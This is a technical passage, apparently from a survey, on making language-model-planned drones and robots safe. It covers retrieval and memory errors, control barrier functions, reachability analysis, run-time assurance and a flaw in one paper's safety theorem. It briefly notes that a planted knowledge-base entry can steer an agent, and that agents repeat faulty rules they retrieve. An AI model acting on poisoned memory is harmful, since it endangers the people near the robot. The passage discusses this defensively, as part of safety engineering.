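The knowledge base may have no entry for the situation. In SAGE-LLM, the search would still return an entry, and the language model might treat it as relevant. One remedy is to ask a person. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation*, tested this with a simulated drone in a burning warehouse that couldn't tell whether it was safe to fly through some smoke. Their system plans one route assuming the smoke is safe and another assuming it isn't. If the routes differ enough, a language model asks the operator a yes-or-no question.

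Asking questions raised the success rate from 77% to 100%, with an average of 1.4 questions per task. A version that asked about every uncertainty also reached 100% but needed 2.0 questions. In 20 real trials, where the drone had to find a box of medicine among decoys, the success rate rose from 35% to 100%. The method works only if the drone notices that it lacks information and can wait for an answer, which a pursuer usually can't do.

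Entries can also go out of date. Suppose the knowledge base contains an instruction to start braking 15 metres from an obstacle. This is safe for the drone in the earlier braking example, which needs 10 metres to stop. If a heavy load halves the drone's deceleration, it needs 20 metres, and following the same instruction causes a crash. The entry still gets the same matching score because its text hasn't changed.

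A wrong match can be hard to notice because the entry may be correct and well written but describe a different situation. Its sensible advice may also make the language model's plan sound more convincing. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents tend to follow the experience they retrieve, which spreads errors and leads them to repeat actions that don't suit the new task. Selectively adding and deleting records improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points across three agents.

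Anyone who can write to the knowledge base can plant a harmful entry, so write access needs as much protection as the control software.

A knowledge base that grows from experience can also regenerate its own mistakes. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which a faulty rule leads an agent to act wrongly, the knowledge base saves a record of those actions, and the language model later derives the same rule from that record. Deleting the original rule doesn't break the cycle, because the records it influenced are still there. The paper's evidence is that older and newer rules are associated, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

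Wang and colleagues also found that the same store can help one language model and harm another. In simulated household tasks, a method called ExpeL, which stores rules drawn from past attempts, lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 29.3% without memory to 7.2%, but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest storing only what happened, writing fresh advice for each task and discarding it afterwards. This raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate to 54.7%. The tasks involved no robots, but SRDrone also stores lessons that a language model draws from its own attempts, so it could have the same problem.

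### Why proofs about motion don't cover retrieval

A proof that a robot stays safe needs the robot's state, a formula for how commands change that state, and a definition of the safe set. A retrieved entry is text in a prompt and affects the motion through the language model, for which engineers have no comparable formula. The matching score can't replace such a formula, because it measures how closely an entry resembles the query, and an entry that matches perfectly can still be wrong.

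Designers can put safety limits where the knowledge base can't affect them. In ELLMER, the basic motion functions limit the arm's speed to 0.05 metres per second and its force to 20 newtons, and keep its hand inside a fixed region. Mon-Williams and colleagues point out that an error by the language model can't override these limits. But the limits don't make the retrieved advice correct. ELLMER's knowledge base can also specify how much force to use on a particular object, and if an entry called for 15 newtons on a fragile cup, that force would be within the limit but might still break the cup.

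A wrong entry in the knowledge base is more serious if the safety calculation uses its numbers. In LLM-Land, the landing system described earlier, the 3-metre buffer around a pedestrian comes from a retrieved entry. A proof could show that the drone stays outside the buffer, but it would have to assume that 3 metres is the right distance. If the right distance were 6 metres, the proof would still be valid, but the drone could fly too close to the pedestrian.

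## Which part of the system can carry a proof of safety?

The best place for a proof is the safety filter, which is a short calculation about where the robot is, how it moves and what it must avoid. Engineers can prove that a robot behind a well-designed filter stays safe whatever the planner asks for, as long as certain assumptions hold. It is much harder to prove anything about the controller that proposes the commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that neural-network controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

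### How a control barrier function works

A common type of filter uses a control barrier function (CBF). This is a number $h(x)$ that the computer calculates from the robot's state $x$, and it is zero or more whenever the robot is in the safe set. For a drone near a round obstacle, a simple choice is

$$h = \text{distance to the obstacle's centre} - \text{radius} - \text{margin}.$$

Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 1 metre, the designer wants a margin of 0.5 metres, and the drone is 3 metres from the obstacle's centre. Then $h = 3 - 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$ metres. Suppose also that the drone is velocity-controlled, meaning that it immediately flies at whatever velocity the computer orders. No real drone does this exactly, but the assumption makes the idea easier to see.

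The filter limits how fast $h$ may shrink:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h.$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If $\gamma$ is 1 per second, the drone may close in at up to 1.5 metres per second when $h$ is 1.5 metres, and 0.5 metres per second when $h$ is 0.5 metres. At the edge of the margin, where $h$ is zero, it may not get any closer.

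The proof that the drone stays outside the margin takes one line. Multiply $h$ by $e^{\gamma t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(h\,e^{\gamma t}\right) = (\dot h + \gamma h)\,e^{\gamma t} \ge 0.$$

The product never decreases, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$. A drone that starts with $h$ at 1.5 metres still has at least 0.55 metres after one second and 0.20 metres after two, and $h$ never reaches zero. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, which replaces $\gamma h$ with any function of $h$ that is zero at $h = 0$ and always increases.

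Some earlier methods forbade $h$ from shrinking at all, which would prevent a drone 100 metres from an obstacle from flying even slightly closer. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) relaxed this condition so that it barely restricts the robot when it is far from danger and becomes strict only near the boundary.

The filter also has to decide what to do with a command that breaks the condition. It picks the permitted command closest to the one the planner or policy wanted:

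$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma h(x).$$

In this formula, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the desired command and $u$ is the command that the motors receive. With one obstacle and no limit on the drone's speed, the answer is a formula that a small onboard computer can evaluate in microseconds. If $n$ is an arrow of length 1 that points from the obstacle to the drone, then

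$$u = u_{\text{des}} + \max\big(0,\; -n \cdot u_{\text{des}} - \gamma h\big)\, n.$$

Suppose the policy orders the drone to fly straight at the obstacle at 4 metres per second. The closing speed $-n \cdot u_{\text{des}}$ is then 4 and $\gamma h$ is 1.5, so the filter adds 2.5 metres per second away from the obstacle, and the drone approaches at 1.5 metres per second. If the order also includes 3 metres per second sideways, the filter doesn't change the sideways part, and the drone curves around the obstacle.

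A drone ordered to fly straight at the centre has a different problem. It slows down as it approaches and then stays near the edge of the margin, where it is safe but makes no progress until the planner picks a way round. Ames and colleagues deliberately designed their version of the optimisation so that the computer may relax the goal but never the safety condition. One of their examples is a car whose driver has set the cruise control to a higher speed than that of the car in front. The controller drops below the set speed to keep a safe distance.

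### Braking distance

The simple $h$ depends only on position, so it fails for a drone with inertia. Suppose a drone is 1.5 metres from the edge of the margin and flying towards it at 10 metres per second. Its $h$ is 1.5, which counts as safe, and the filter reduces the commanded speed to 1.5 metres per second. But at the braking rate from the earlier examples, 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs $10^2 / (2 \times 5) = 10$ metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at almost 9 metres per second.

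Starting the filter earlier doesn't necessarily help. If the designer had set $\gamma$ to 2 per second, the filter would have allowed 10 metres per second until the drone was 5 metres from the edge of the margin, half the distance the drone needs.

The mistake is to treat every state without a collision as safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. A useful safe set has to leave out such states, so $h$ has to include speed. For a drone heading straight at an obstacle, one choice is

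$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the edge of the margin, $v$ is the closing speed and $a$ is the strongest braking available. This $h$ is the room left over after an emergency stop. For the drone in the example it is $1.5 - 10 = -8.5$ metres, which correctly marks the drone as unsafe. At the same distance, the drone would be safe at any speed up to about 3.9 metres per second.

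Unlike the simple version, this one also ensures that the filter can always find a permitted command, because full braking is always permitted. When the drone brakes as hard as it can, its distance to the edge shrinks by $v$ metres per second, but its stopping distance shrinks just as fast, so $h$ doesn't change. For a CBF to be valid, every state in the safe set must have a permitted command within the motors' limits.

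Wang and colleagues write that it is fairly easy to build a controller from a control barrier function (CBF) but much harder to find the CBF, and that no universal formula exists. Limits on the commands make the search harder. Zhao and colleagues omit these limits from their CBF condition for SAGE-LLM, so the command can be any vector of real numbers, however large. A drone that met their condition on paper could still need more braking than its motors can provide.

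### Moving obstacles

Suppose the velocity-controlled drone again has $h$ at 1.5 metres, but the obstacle now flies towards it at 4 metres per second. The obstacle's motion alone shrinks $h$ by 4 metres per second, and the condition allows $h$ to shrink by at most 1.5 metres per second, so the drone has to back away at 2.5 metres per second or faster.

A drone that can't fly at 2.5 metres per second has no guarantee, and that speed is enough only at first, because the condition becomes stricter as $h$ shrinks. When $h$ is half a metre, the drone has to retreat at 3.5 metres per second, and at the edge of the margin it has to match the obstacle's 4 metres per second. A slower drone might still escape by moving sideways if the obstacle flies in a straight line, but an obstacle that steers can follow it.

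The filter must also account for the obstacle's motion. If it treats the obstacle as stationary, it lets the drone fly forward at up to 1.5 metres per second while the obstacle approaches at 4 metres per second. The 1.5-metre gap between them then closes in about a third of a second.

### Other ways to build a filter

The braking formula is cautious because it considers only braking, so it marks a drone as unsafe even when the drone could swerve around the obstacle. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second can't stop within 7 metres, but if it accelerates sideways at 5 metres per second squared, it moves 1.5 metres to the side in under 0.8 seconds and passes the obstacle with its margin intact.

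Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis considers every possible manoeuvre. For each starting state, it calculates how far the robot can stay from danger if it makes the best possible choices from then on. Wang and colleagues write this as

$$V(x) = \sup_{u} \min_{\tau \ge 0} \ell\big(x(\tau)\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the distance to danger at each moment $\tau$. The minimum picks out the robot's closest approach, and the supremum picks the series of commands that keeps this closest approach as far away as possible. If $V$ is negative, no series of commands can prevent a violation. The states with $V$ at zero or above therefore form the largest possible safe set.

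Reachability analysis can also treat a disturbance or another vehicle as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. The calculation is then a game in which one side tries to increase the minimum separation and the other tries to reduce it. The result holds against any opponent whose speed and acceleration stay within the assumed limits, whatever its strategy, so this method is the most natural basis for a guarantee in a pursuit.

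The main drawback is the amount of computation. The classical method divides the possible states into a grid and solves for $V$ at every point. Wang and colleagues use it on a simulated car on a racetrack. The car's state has five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. A grid with 100 values for each number would have 10 billion points. Tracking just the relative position and velocity of two drones in three dimensions takes six numbers, so the same kind of grid would have a trillion points. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), learned approximations have made larger systems practical. But a neural network that approximates $V$ can be wrong in places, and the proof fails there unless someone bounds the error.

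Checking a planned escape takes less computation than mapping the whole safe set. The designer chooses a backup controller, such as one that brakes to a hover. Before sending each command to the motors, the filter simulates the drone carrying it out and then switching to the backup. If the simulated drone comes to rest safely, the filter lets the command through; otherwise, it switches to the backup immediately.

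Suppose the filter runs ten times a second and the drone is flying at 10 metres per second, 12 metres from the edge of the margin. The drone travels 1 metre per step and needs 10 metres to stop. The filter allows the first two steps, which leave 11 metres and then 10. A third step would leave only 9, so the filter rejects that command and brakes, and the drone stops at the edge of the margin. The proof repeats this argument for every step. Because the filter only allows steps that leave the backup usable, the backup is always available when the drone needs it.

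A hover is only one possible backup. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling for fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air, and safe orbits for spacecraft. They also describe a version in which a neural network or another untrusted program proposes the escape route. The filter simulates the proposed route and accepts it only if it is safe. If it isn't, the robot still has the last route that passed. In principle, a language model could also propose the routes.

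Predictive safety filters use a similar idea, but they use an optimiser to search for an escape route, much as model predictive control does. They can find a swerve where a fixed braking manoeuvre would fail, but the optimiser has to finish on time. Both methods depend on simulating the future accurately, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the simulation becomes more sensitive to noise as the escape route gets longer.

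A gameplay filter, introduced in 2024, simulates a short match at each step between its own safety policy and an adversary, both trained in advance. It blocks a command if the robot would lose the match that follows it. This is practical for robots that are too complicated for grid-based reachability analysis. However, the learned adversary has to be at least as dangerous as anything the robot will meet. If a real opponent finds a move that the adversary never learned, the filter may approve a command that leads to a collision.

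Wang and colleagues explain that a filter with two controllers can switch rapidly between them near the boundary, making the robot jerk, whereas a CBF filter usually adjusts commands smoothly. Some switching systems avoid the jerking by staying with the backup controller until the danger has clearly passed.

### What the proofs assume

All of these proofs assume that the robot starts in the safe set, its sensing is accurate, commands stay within the motors' limits, and the filter runs on time. They also require a model of how the robot moves and a bound on what other vehicles can do.

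Wind is one way for the model of the motion to be wrong. Imagine that a gust pushes the velocity-controlled drone towards the obstacle at up to half a metre per second and that the filter doesn't include it. The condition that actually holds is then

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h - 0.5.$$

With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, $h$ can fall below zero, but no lower than $-0.5$ metres. The drone could use up its whole margin and just touch the obstacle. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves a general result of this kind, in which a disturbed robot stays inside an enlarged version of its safe set. A designer who knows the maximum gust speed can subtract it from the permitted closing speed and keep the full margin.

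Sensor errors are manageable if they have a known limit. When a drone's estimate of its distance to an obstacle is wrong by at most 0.3 metres, an extra 0.3 metres of margin makes up for it. If a camera misses the obstacle altogether, the error has no such limit. Some methods replace the limit with a probability. *Learning Safe, Optimal, Real-Time Flight Interaction with Deep Confidence-enhanced Reachability Guarantee* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) simulates a drone that flies through a fast-moving gate, and calculates where the drone could be next at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. The paper states that this confidence level bounds the probability of collision only if the noise follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Large errors are very rare under a bell curve but common when a sensor loses track of an object.

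Timing matters because the drone keeps following its last command until the next one arrives. At a closing speed of 1.5 metres per second, the drone in the first example reaches the edge of its margin after 1 second without an update and hits the obstacle after about 1.3 seconds. A filter that runs many times a second can correct the command well before then. If the filter ran only when a language model produced an answer, about every three seconds, the drone would crash between answers.

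A designer also has to assume a maximum speed for approaching opponents. With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, a drone designed for obstacles that approach at up to 4 metres per second can hover as long as $h$ is at least 4 metres. If the assumed maximum is 20 metres per second, the drone starts to retreat when $h$ falls below 20 metres. A high maximum can therefore make it impossible to intercept anything, but the drone has no guarantee against opponents that exceed the maximum. A pursuer also has to get close to its target, so its designers may have to leave the target out of the list of obstacles. The proof then doesn't cover a collision with the target.

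Safety conditions that are each valid alone can also contradict each other. For example, the retreating drone might have a wall directly behind it, 1 metre beyond its margin. The approaching obstacle requires the drone to back away at 2.5 metres per second, but the condition for the wall allows at most 1 metre per second. No velocity satisfies both, so the optimisation has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar conflict between ground avoidance and a geofence, a virtual boundary that an aircraft must not cross. One existing system deals with the most critical danger first and may cross the geofence to avoid the ground. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists requirements for every filter, including a fallback for failed optimisations, fresh state estimates and corrections that the robot can carry out.

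### Why the planner doesn't have to be trusted

None of these assumptions is about the planner. The proof for the velocity-controlled drone used only one fact about the final command, that it met the condition on $\dot h$. The desired command $u_{\text{des}}$ appears only in the part of the optimisation that measures how much the filter changed it. The drone therefore stays outside the margin whether $u_{\text{des}}$ comes from a person, a learned policy, a language model or a random number generator.

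Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers don't have to verify the filter again when someone changes the main controller, and that verification doesn't get harder as the controller becomes more complex. This is useful for hybrids because companies replace their language models every few months. Changing the model could invalidate a proof about the whole system. For example, the stability argument that Du and Chan outline needs a bound on how likely the model is to make errors of a given size, so a new model would need a new bound.

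The proof applies only if every command passes through the filter, including the emergency ones, and if the planner has no control over the filter's settings. SAGE-LLM leaves its avoidance commands unchecked, and LLM-Land lets the language model set the safety buffer.

*Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a designer can limit what the model controls. The drone flies with a local learned policy and queries a remote language model only when it seems stuck. The model must choose from a fixed list of recovery skills. Software on the drone's side reads the answer, verifies it and passes it through a safety shield. If any step fails, the drone falls back on local behaviour.

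In 40 simulated runs of the harder scenarios, the drone with the language model reached its goal without a collision or a failed call to the model 38 times, compared with 2 times for the local policy alone. Both setups used the same shield, so it can't explain the difference. The language model got the drone unstuck, and the checks limited the effect of a bad answer. However, these measured rates don't guarantee safety.

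A filter can't make up for a poor planner. A poor planner can still leave the drone stuck and keep it near the edge of the safe set, where small errors in the filter's model or the sensors matter most. Hobbs and colleagues say that a filter should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. So a language-model planner's judgement still needs testing, even when the filter has a sound proof.

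### How aviation uses the argument

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, because the safety check happens during the flight. The usual alternative, design-time assurance, shows before the flight that the software is correct. This is very difficult for a neural network, and testing can't substitute for it. Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit in commercial aviation of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing alone, at 95% confidence, an operator would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight.

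Fighter jets already use run-time assurance to protect human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS continuously simulates this one manoeuvre and takes over if the simulated path would hit the terrain. It would work the same way if software were flying the jet.

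The requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot's comment to researchers helps explain this order: a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The system is also inactive during landing and refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. So even a very successful safety filter sometimes offers no protection, and an operator needs to know when.

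The main standard on the subject is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which ASTM lists as active. It describes an architecture in which run-time assurance meets the safety requirements for a complex function that its developers have not assured in the usual way. According to ASTM, the function can also be an off-the-shelf product not developed to traditional aerospace standards.

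Under the standard, the proof of safety rests on the parts around the complex function rather than on the function itself. The standard sets requirements for defining the safe boundaries and for determining how much the system covers. ASTM also requires the run-time assurance components to meet the design assurance level that a safety assessment assigns to them. If the assessment finds that a failed monitor could cause a fatal crash, for example, engineers would have to develop the monitor to a correspondingly strict level. A language model's unpredictability is acceptable in a planner outside these components, but not in the monitor, the backup controller or the switch between them.

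The first edition of the ASTM standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft and offered guidance on what evidence to give the aviation authority. The 2021 edition applies to aircraft systems in general. Hobbs and colleagues write that it also allows types of filter other than switching to a backup, which could include CBF filters. An engineer from the US Federal Aviation Administration co-wrote the paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues that explains the reasoning behind the revision. Regulators clearly know the argument, although following the standard doesn't by itself get an aircraft approved.

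The standard's 2021 text lists deep neural networks and reinforcement learning among its keywords, but not language models. However, the architecture doesn't depend on what the complex function is. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) interpreted "complex function" in the standard's first edition as any component that uses machine learning, and accepted that the component might still behave unexpectedly as long as this couldn't affect safety. A language-model planner would fit this interpretation too.

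The boundaries are more likely to cause difficulty. Hobbs and colleagues describe a layered design with a separate monitor for each level of control, from the motors up to the mission planner. At the lowest level, a boundary is a distance, a speed or an angle, which a monitor can compare with a sensor reading. At the level of the mission planner, the monitor has to evaluate an assignment such as "search the area near the school". A designer can express part of this as numerical limits that a filter can enforce, such as a minimum altitude over the school, but the proof does not cover whether the assignment is sensible.

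## Can a command given in words be proved safe?

An ordinary safety filter checks a motor command. Zhao and colleagues claim provable safety at an earlier stage, for the instructions that SAGE-LLM's language model writes, such as "evade left". Equations of motion can't take words as input, so their method first translates the instruction into a set of flight directions and then tries to prove a safety property of that set. The first step is sound but limited, and the second has a gap, at least as the paper's main text states it. The known ways to close the gap all change what the proof is about.

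### From an instruction to a cone

The direction $d_0$ and the allowed deviation $\theta$ behind each of SAGE-LLM's instructions describe a cone:

$$C = \{\, d : \|d\| = 1,\; d \cdot d_0 \ge \cos\theta \,\}.$$

The 10-degree cone for precise tracking contains less than 1% of all directions, and the 60-degree cone for emergency evasion contains a quarter of them.

Because the list of instructions is fixed, an engineer can inspect every translation in advance, and the proof doesn't depend on interpreting free text. But the proof can't show that the planner picked the right instruction. For example, the whole cone for "evade left" may be free of obstacles while the target escapes to the right.

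A cone contains infinitely many directions, so Zhao and colleagues cover it with a few basis directions. Each basis direction $i$ has its own barrier function $h_i$ and its own control $u_i$. They treat any other direction in the cone as a mixture, with weights $w_i$ that are zero or more and add up to 1:

$$h = \sum_i w_i h_i, \qquad u = \sum_i w_i u_i.$$

They call the construction a fuzzy control barrier function. "Fuzzy" comes from fuzzy logic, in which something can belong partly to several categories. For example, a direction can be mostly "left" and slightly "up".

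### The step that fails

The theorem assumes that each control is safe for its own barrier function. For a velocity-controlled drone, this means

$$\nabla h_i \cdot u_i \ge -\alpha(h_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The left side is the rate at which $u_i$ changes $h_i$. The function $\alpha$ sets how fast $h_i$ may shrink, and in the earlier examples it was simply $\gamma h$. The theorem concludes that the mixed control is safe for the mixed function:

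$$\nabla h \cdot u \ge -\alpha(h).$$

This looks plausible, because a weighted average of true inequalities is also true. However, the left side of the conclusion isn't the average of the left sides of the assumptions. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$\nabla h \cdot u = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j \, \nabla h_i \cdot u_j.$$

The assumption covers only the terms in which $i$ and $j$ are the same. It does not limit the cross terms, each of which measures how a control designed for one barrier function affects another.

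A small example shows that they can break the theorem. A drone flies in a corridor 1 metre wide, at position $x$ between a left wall at 0 and a right wall at 1. The control $u$ is its sideways velocity, so $\dot x = u$. The barrier functions are the distances to the two walls, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 1 - x$, and each may shrink at a rate no greater than its own value ($\alpha(h) = h$, with $\gamma$ at 1 per second). The drone is in the middle, so both functions are 0.5 metres and each may shrink by at most 0.5 metres per second.

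The first control, $u_1 = -0.5$, approaches the left wall at exactly the permitted speed. The second, $u_2 = -10$, flies away from the right wall at 10 metres per second, which is perfectly safe as far as the right wall is concerned. Both assumptions therefore hold. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the mixed control is

$$u = 0.9 \times (-0.5) + 0.1 \times (-10) = -1.45.$$

The mixed function is $0.9x + 0.1(1-x) = 0.8x + 0.1$, which is 0.5 in the middle of the corridor. It may therefore fall by at most 0.5 per second, but it actually falls by $0.8 \times 1.45 = 1.16$. The four terms of the double sum show why:

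| | Effect of $u_1$ | Effect of $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| On the left-wall function | −0.405 | −0.900 |
| On the right-wall function | +0.045 | +0.100 |

Most of the fall comes from the −0.900, the left-wall effect of a control that only had to be safe for the right wall.

This can end in a crash. Suppose the first control keeps steering the drone toward the left wall at the fastest permitted speed, which drops as the drone gets closer, and the second keeps commanding 10 metres per second to the left. Each still satisfies its own condition, but the drone hits the wall after about 0.4 seconds.

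A command of 10 metres per second is extreme in a 1-metre corridor, and Zhao and colleagues' condition allows it only because they leave out the motors' limits. But the argument would fail even with limits included. If no control could exceed 1 metre per second, the drone would still hit the wall, after about 1.9 seconds.

A better defence is that SAGE-LLM's basis directions all lie in the same cone, so their controls are probably more alike than the two in this example. In a 10-degree cone, any two directions are at most 20 degrees apart, and the cross terms may well be harmless. In a 60-degree cone, two directions can be 120 degrees apart, so flying along one means moving backwards along the other. The theorem is therefore weakest for emergency evasions, which use the wider cone. A proof could use the cone's narrowness to bound the cross terms, but it would have to calculate the bound,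 and the main text assumes only that each control is safe for its own function.

### What the average hides

Even without cross terms, the step to the mixed condition needs the function $\alpha$ to have the right shape. Suppose one control satisfies every condition. Averaging the conditions then shows that $h$ shrinks no faster than $\sum_i w_i \alpha(h_i)$, but the theorem needs it to shrink no faster than $\alpha(\sum_i w_i h_i)$. The second follows from the first if

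$$\sum_i w_i\, \alpha(h_i) \le \alpha\Big(\sum_i w_i h_i\Big),$$

which holds for all weights and values only when $\alpha$ is concave, meaning that its graph is straight or bends downwards.

A straight line such as $\gamma h$ qualifies, but $\alpha(h) = h^2$ doesn't. For example, with $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 0$ and equal weights, the separate conditions let the mixed function fall at a rate of up to 2, while the mixed condition allows only 1. This is a minor problem because a designer can choose a straight line.

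The average itself is a bigger problem. When the drone in the corridor touches the left wall, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1, so the mixed function is 0.1, which still counts as safe. It doesn't reach zero until the drone is 12.5 centimetres inside the wall. The error is much larger on the other side. A drone 4 metres beyond the right wall has a mixed value of 4.1, compared with 0.5 for one in the middle of the corridor. So even a correct proof that the mixed function stays above zero wouldn't show that the drone stays between the walls.

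The weights can also cause trouble if they change during the flight. A drone that hovers 0.2 metres from the left wall has a mixed value of 0.26 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 with equal weights. Changing the weights can therefore make the drone look safer or less safe when it hasn't moved. To account for this, a proof has to include an extra term, $\sum_i \dot w_i h_i$.

### What the obstacle check establishes

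SAGE-LLM also has a more direct check for obstacles, which doesn't depend on the theorem. It predicts where the drone would be if it flew in each direction in the cone, finds the prediction closest to an obstacle and subtracts a safety margin. In simple notation,

$$s(C) = \min_{d \in C} D\big(\hat p(d)\big) - \delta,$$

where $\hat p(d)$ is the predicted position for direction $d$, $D$ is the distance from there to the nearest obstacle, and $\delta$ is the margin. The instruction passes if $s(C)$ is zero or more.

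The minimum is the right choice here because one dangerous direction makes it negative, however safe the others are. If the predictions are accurate, the drone will be at least $\delta$ from every obstacle at the predicted moment, whichever direction in the cone it took. This result covers the whole instruction without averaging.

Wide cones are harder to approve. Suppose the drone would fly 5 metres within the prediction time, and a sphere with a radius of 1 metre is centred 5 metres away, 40 degrees to the left of the cone's central direction. With a margin of half a metre, a 10-degree cone passes with about 1.1 metres to spare. A 60-degree cone fails because one of its directions leads straight to the centre of the sphere, even though most of the others are free. The instructions that give the drone the most freedom in an emergency are therefore the most likely to be rejected, and each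 rejection passes control to the avoidance controller.

How useful an approval is depends on how far ahead the check predicts. Suppose it predicts half a second ahead, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second has 8 metres of free space beyond the margin. The drone passes with 3 metres left, even though it needs 10 metres to stop at the braking rate from the earlier examples. It may still be able to swerve, but the check hasn't shown that it can. The approval also expires after half a second. If the system repeats the check only when the language model gives a new answer, and an answer takes three seconds, the drone flies without a valid approval most of the time.

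A longer prediction helps with stationary obstacles but makes moving ones harder to handle. If another drone can fly at 10 metres per second in any direction, the check must treat everything within 5 metres of it as dangerous for a half-second prediction, and everything within 20 metres for a two-second one. With the longer prediction, the check would reject almost every instruction near another drone. Assuming that the other drone will fly straight allows the check to approve more instructions, but its result no longer holds if that drone turns.

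*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a more complete look-ahead argument. GPT-4o writes a short plan of speeds and turning rates for a small wheeled robot. Software then calculates a reachable set for each step, which is a region guaranteed to contain the robot despite sensor noise and small disturbances. If any region touches an obstacle, the software adjusts the plan. Every approved plan must end with the robot stopped.

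The proof uses the same argument as for a backup controller. If a plan fails its check and the software can't repair it in time, the robot continues with the previous plan, which has already passed.

Hafez and colleagues compared this with a filter that checks only one step ahead. The one-step filter had to keep the robot 0.5 metres from obstacles, while theirs needed 0.1 metres, and it still failed to prevent some collisions. Looking further ahead takes more computation. On an ordinary laptop processor, the analysis took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and three planned steps, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and ten steps. This was fast enough for their robot, which was limited to half a metre per second and whose language model could answer at most 1.5 times a second.

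The proof assumes that obstacles don't move, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that it can stop within a known number of steps and stay stopped indefinitely. Drone pursuit breaks the first assumption, and a stopped drone can still be hit by another drone. But the proof's way of handling failed plans would be useful in SAGE-LLM. When Hafez and colleagues' check rejects a plan, the robot falls back on one that has already passed, whereas SAGE-LLM switches to an avoidance controller whose commands haven't been checked. The look-ahead result therefore covers only flight under instructions that passed the check, and only if the pursuit policy stays inside the approved cone.

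Zhao and colleagues report the violations in their test flights only as overall rates, so readers cannot tell whether the pursuit policy or the avoidance controller was flying the drone when each one occurred.

### Repairing the proof

The cross terms disappear if the drone uses one control that satisfies every condition. *SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2023) calls this the control-sharing property and treats several barrier functions as compatible when the same controller keeps the system inside all of their safe sets. In the middle of the corridor, the left wall permits any velocity of −0.5 or above and the right wall permits any velocity up to 0.5, so any velocity from −0.5 to 0.5 satisfies both. A standard filter would change the mixed command of −1.45 to −0.5.

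The existence of such a control needs its own proof. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, note that most results on barrier functions cover only one constraint. They prove compatibility when each constraint is an upper or lower limit on one of the system's outputs and the controls can steer those outputs independently. In the corridor, which is a simple case, the permitted velocities at any position between the walls run from $-x$ to $1 - x$. This range is never empty because the right wall is to the right of the left one.

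Cohen and colleagues' result doesn't account for limits on the controls, and those limits can make compatible conditions incompatible. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) gives an algorithm for checking this, which an engineer runs once before the robot uses the filter. For SAGE-LLM, the engineer would have to run it for the barrier functions of every cone on the list, which is a finite job because the list is fixed.

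Mixing controls isn't wrong in itself. Xiao, Wang and Rus (2024), in *ABNet*, prove that it is safe under a stronger assumption than Zhao and colleagues'. ABNet is a neural network with several output branches, and each branch solves a small optimisation that makes its control satisfy all the safety conditions, not just one. The network then averages the controls with weights that add up to 1. In the notation used here, with $j$ for the condition and $k$ for the branch,

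$$\nabla h_j \cdot u = \sum_k w_k \,\nabla h_j \cdot u_k \ge \sum_k w_k \big(-\alpha(h_j)\big) = -\alpha(h_j).$$

Xiao and colleagues average the controls but not the barrier functions, so each barrier condition still holds separately. The proof doesn't need $\alpha$ to be concave, because every term contains the same $h_j$. It does assume that each control satisfies every condition before averaging. In the corridor, this assumption would rule out $u_2 = -10$, which breaks the condition for the left wall.

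Their experiments also show what can happen without the assumption. In one, a simulated robot had to steer round an obstacle with noisy inputs. Xiao and colleagues recorded the lowest value of the safety function over 100 runs, where any value below zero is a violation. The lowest value for a single ordinary network was −14.1. Merging several such networks raised it to −2.1 with one method but lowered it to −35.1 with another. For ABNet with ten branches, it was 12.6. In this test, only the controllers with a safety condition built in stayed above zero.

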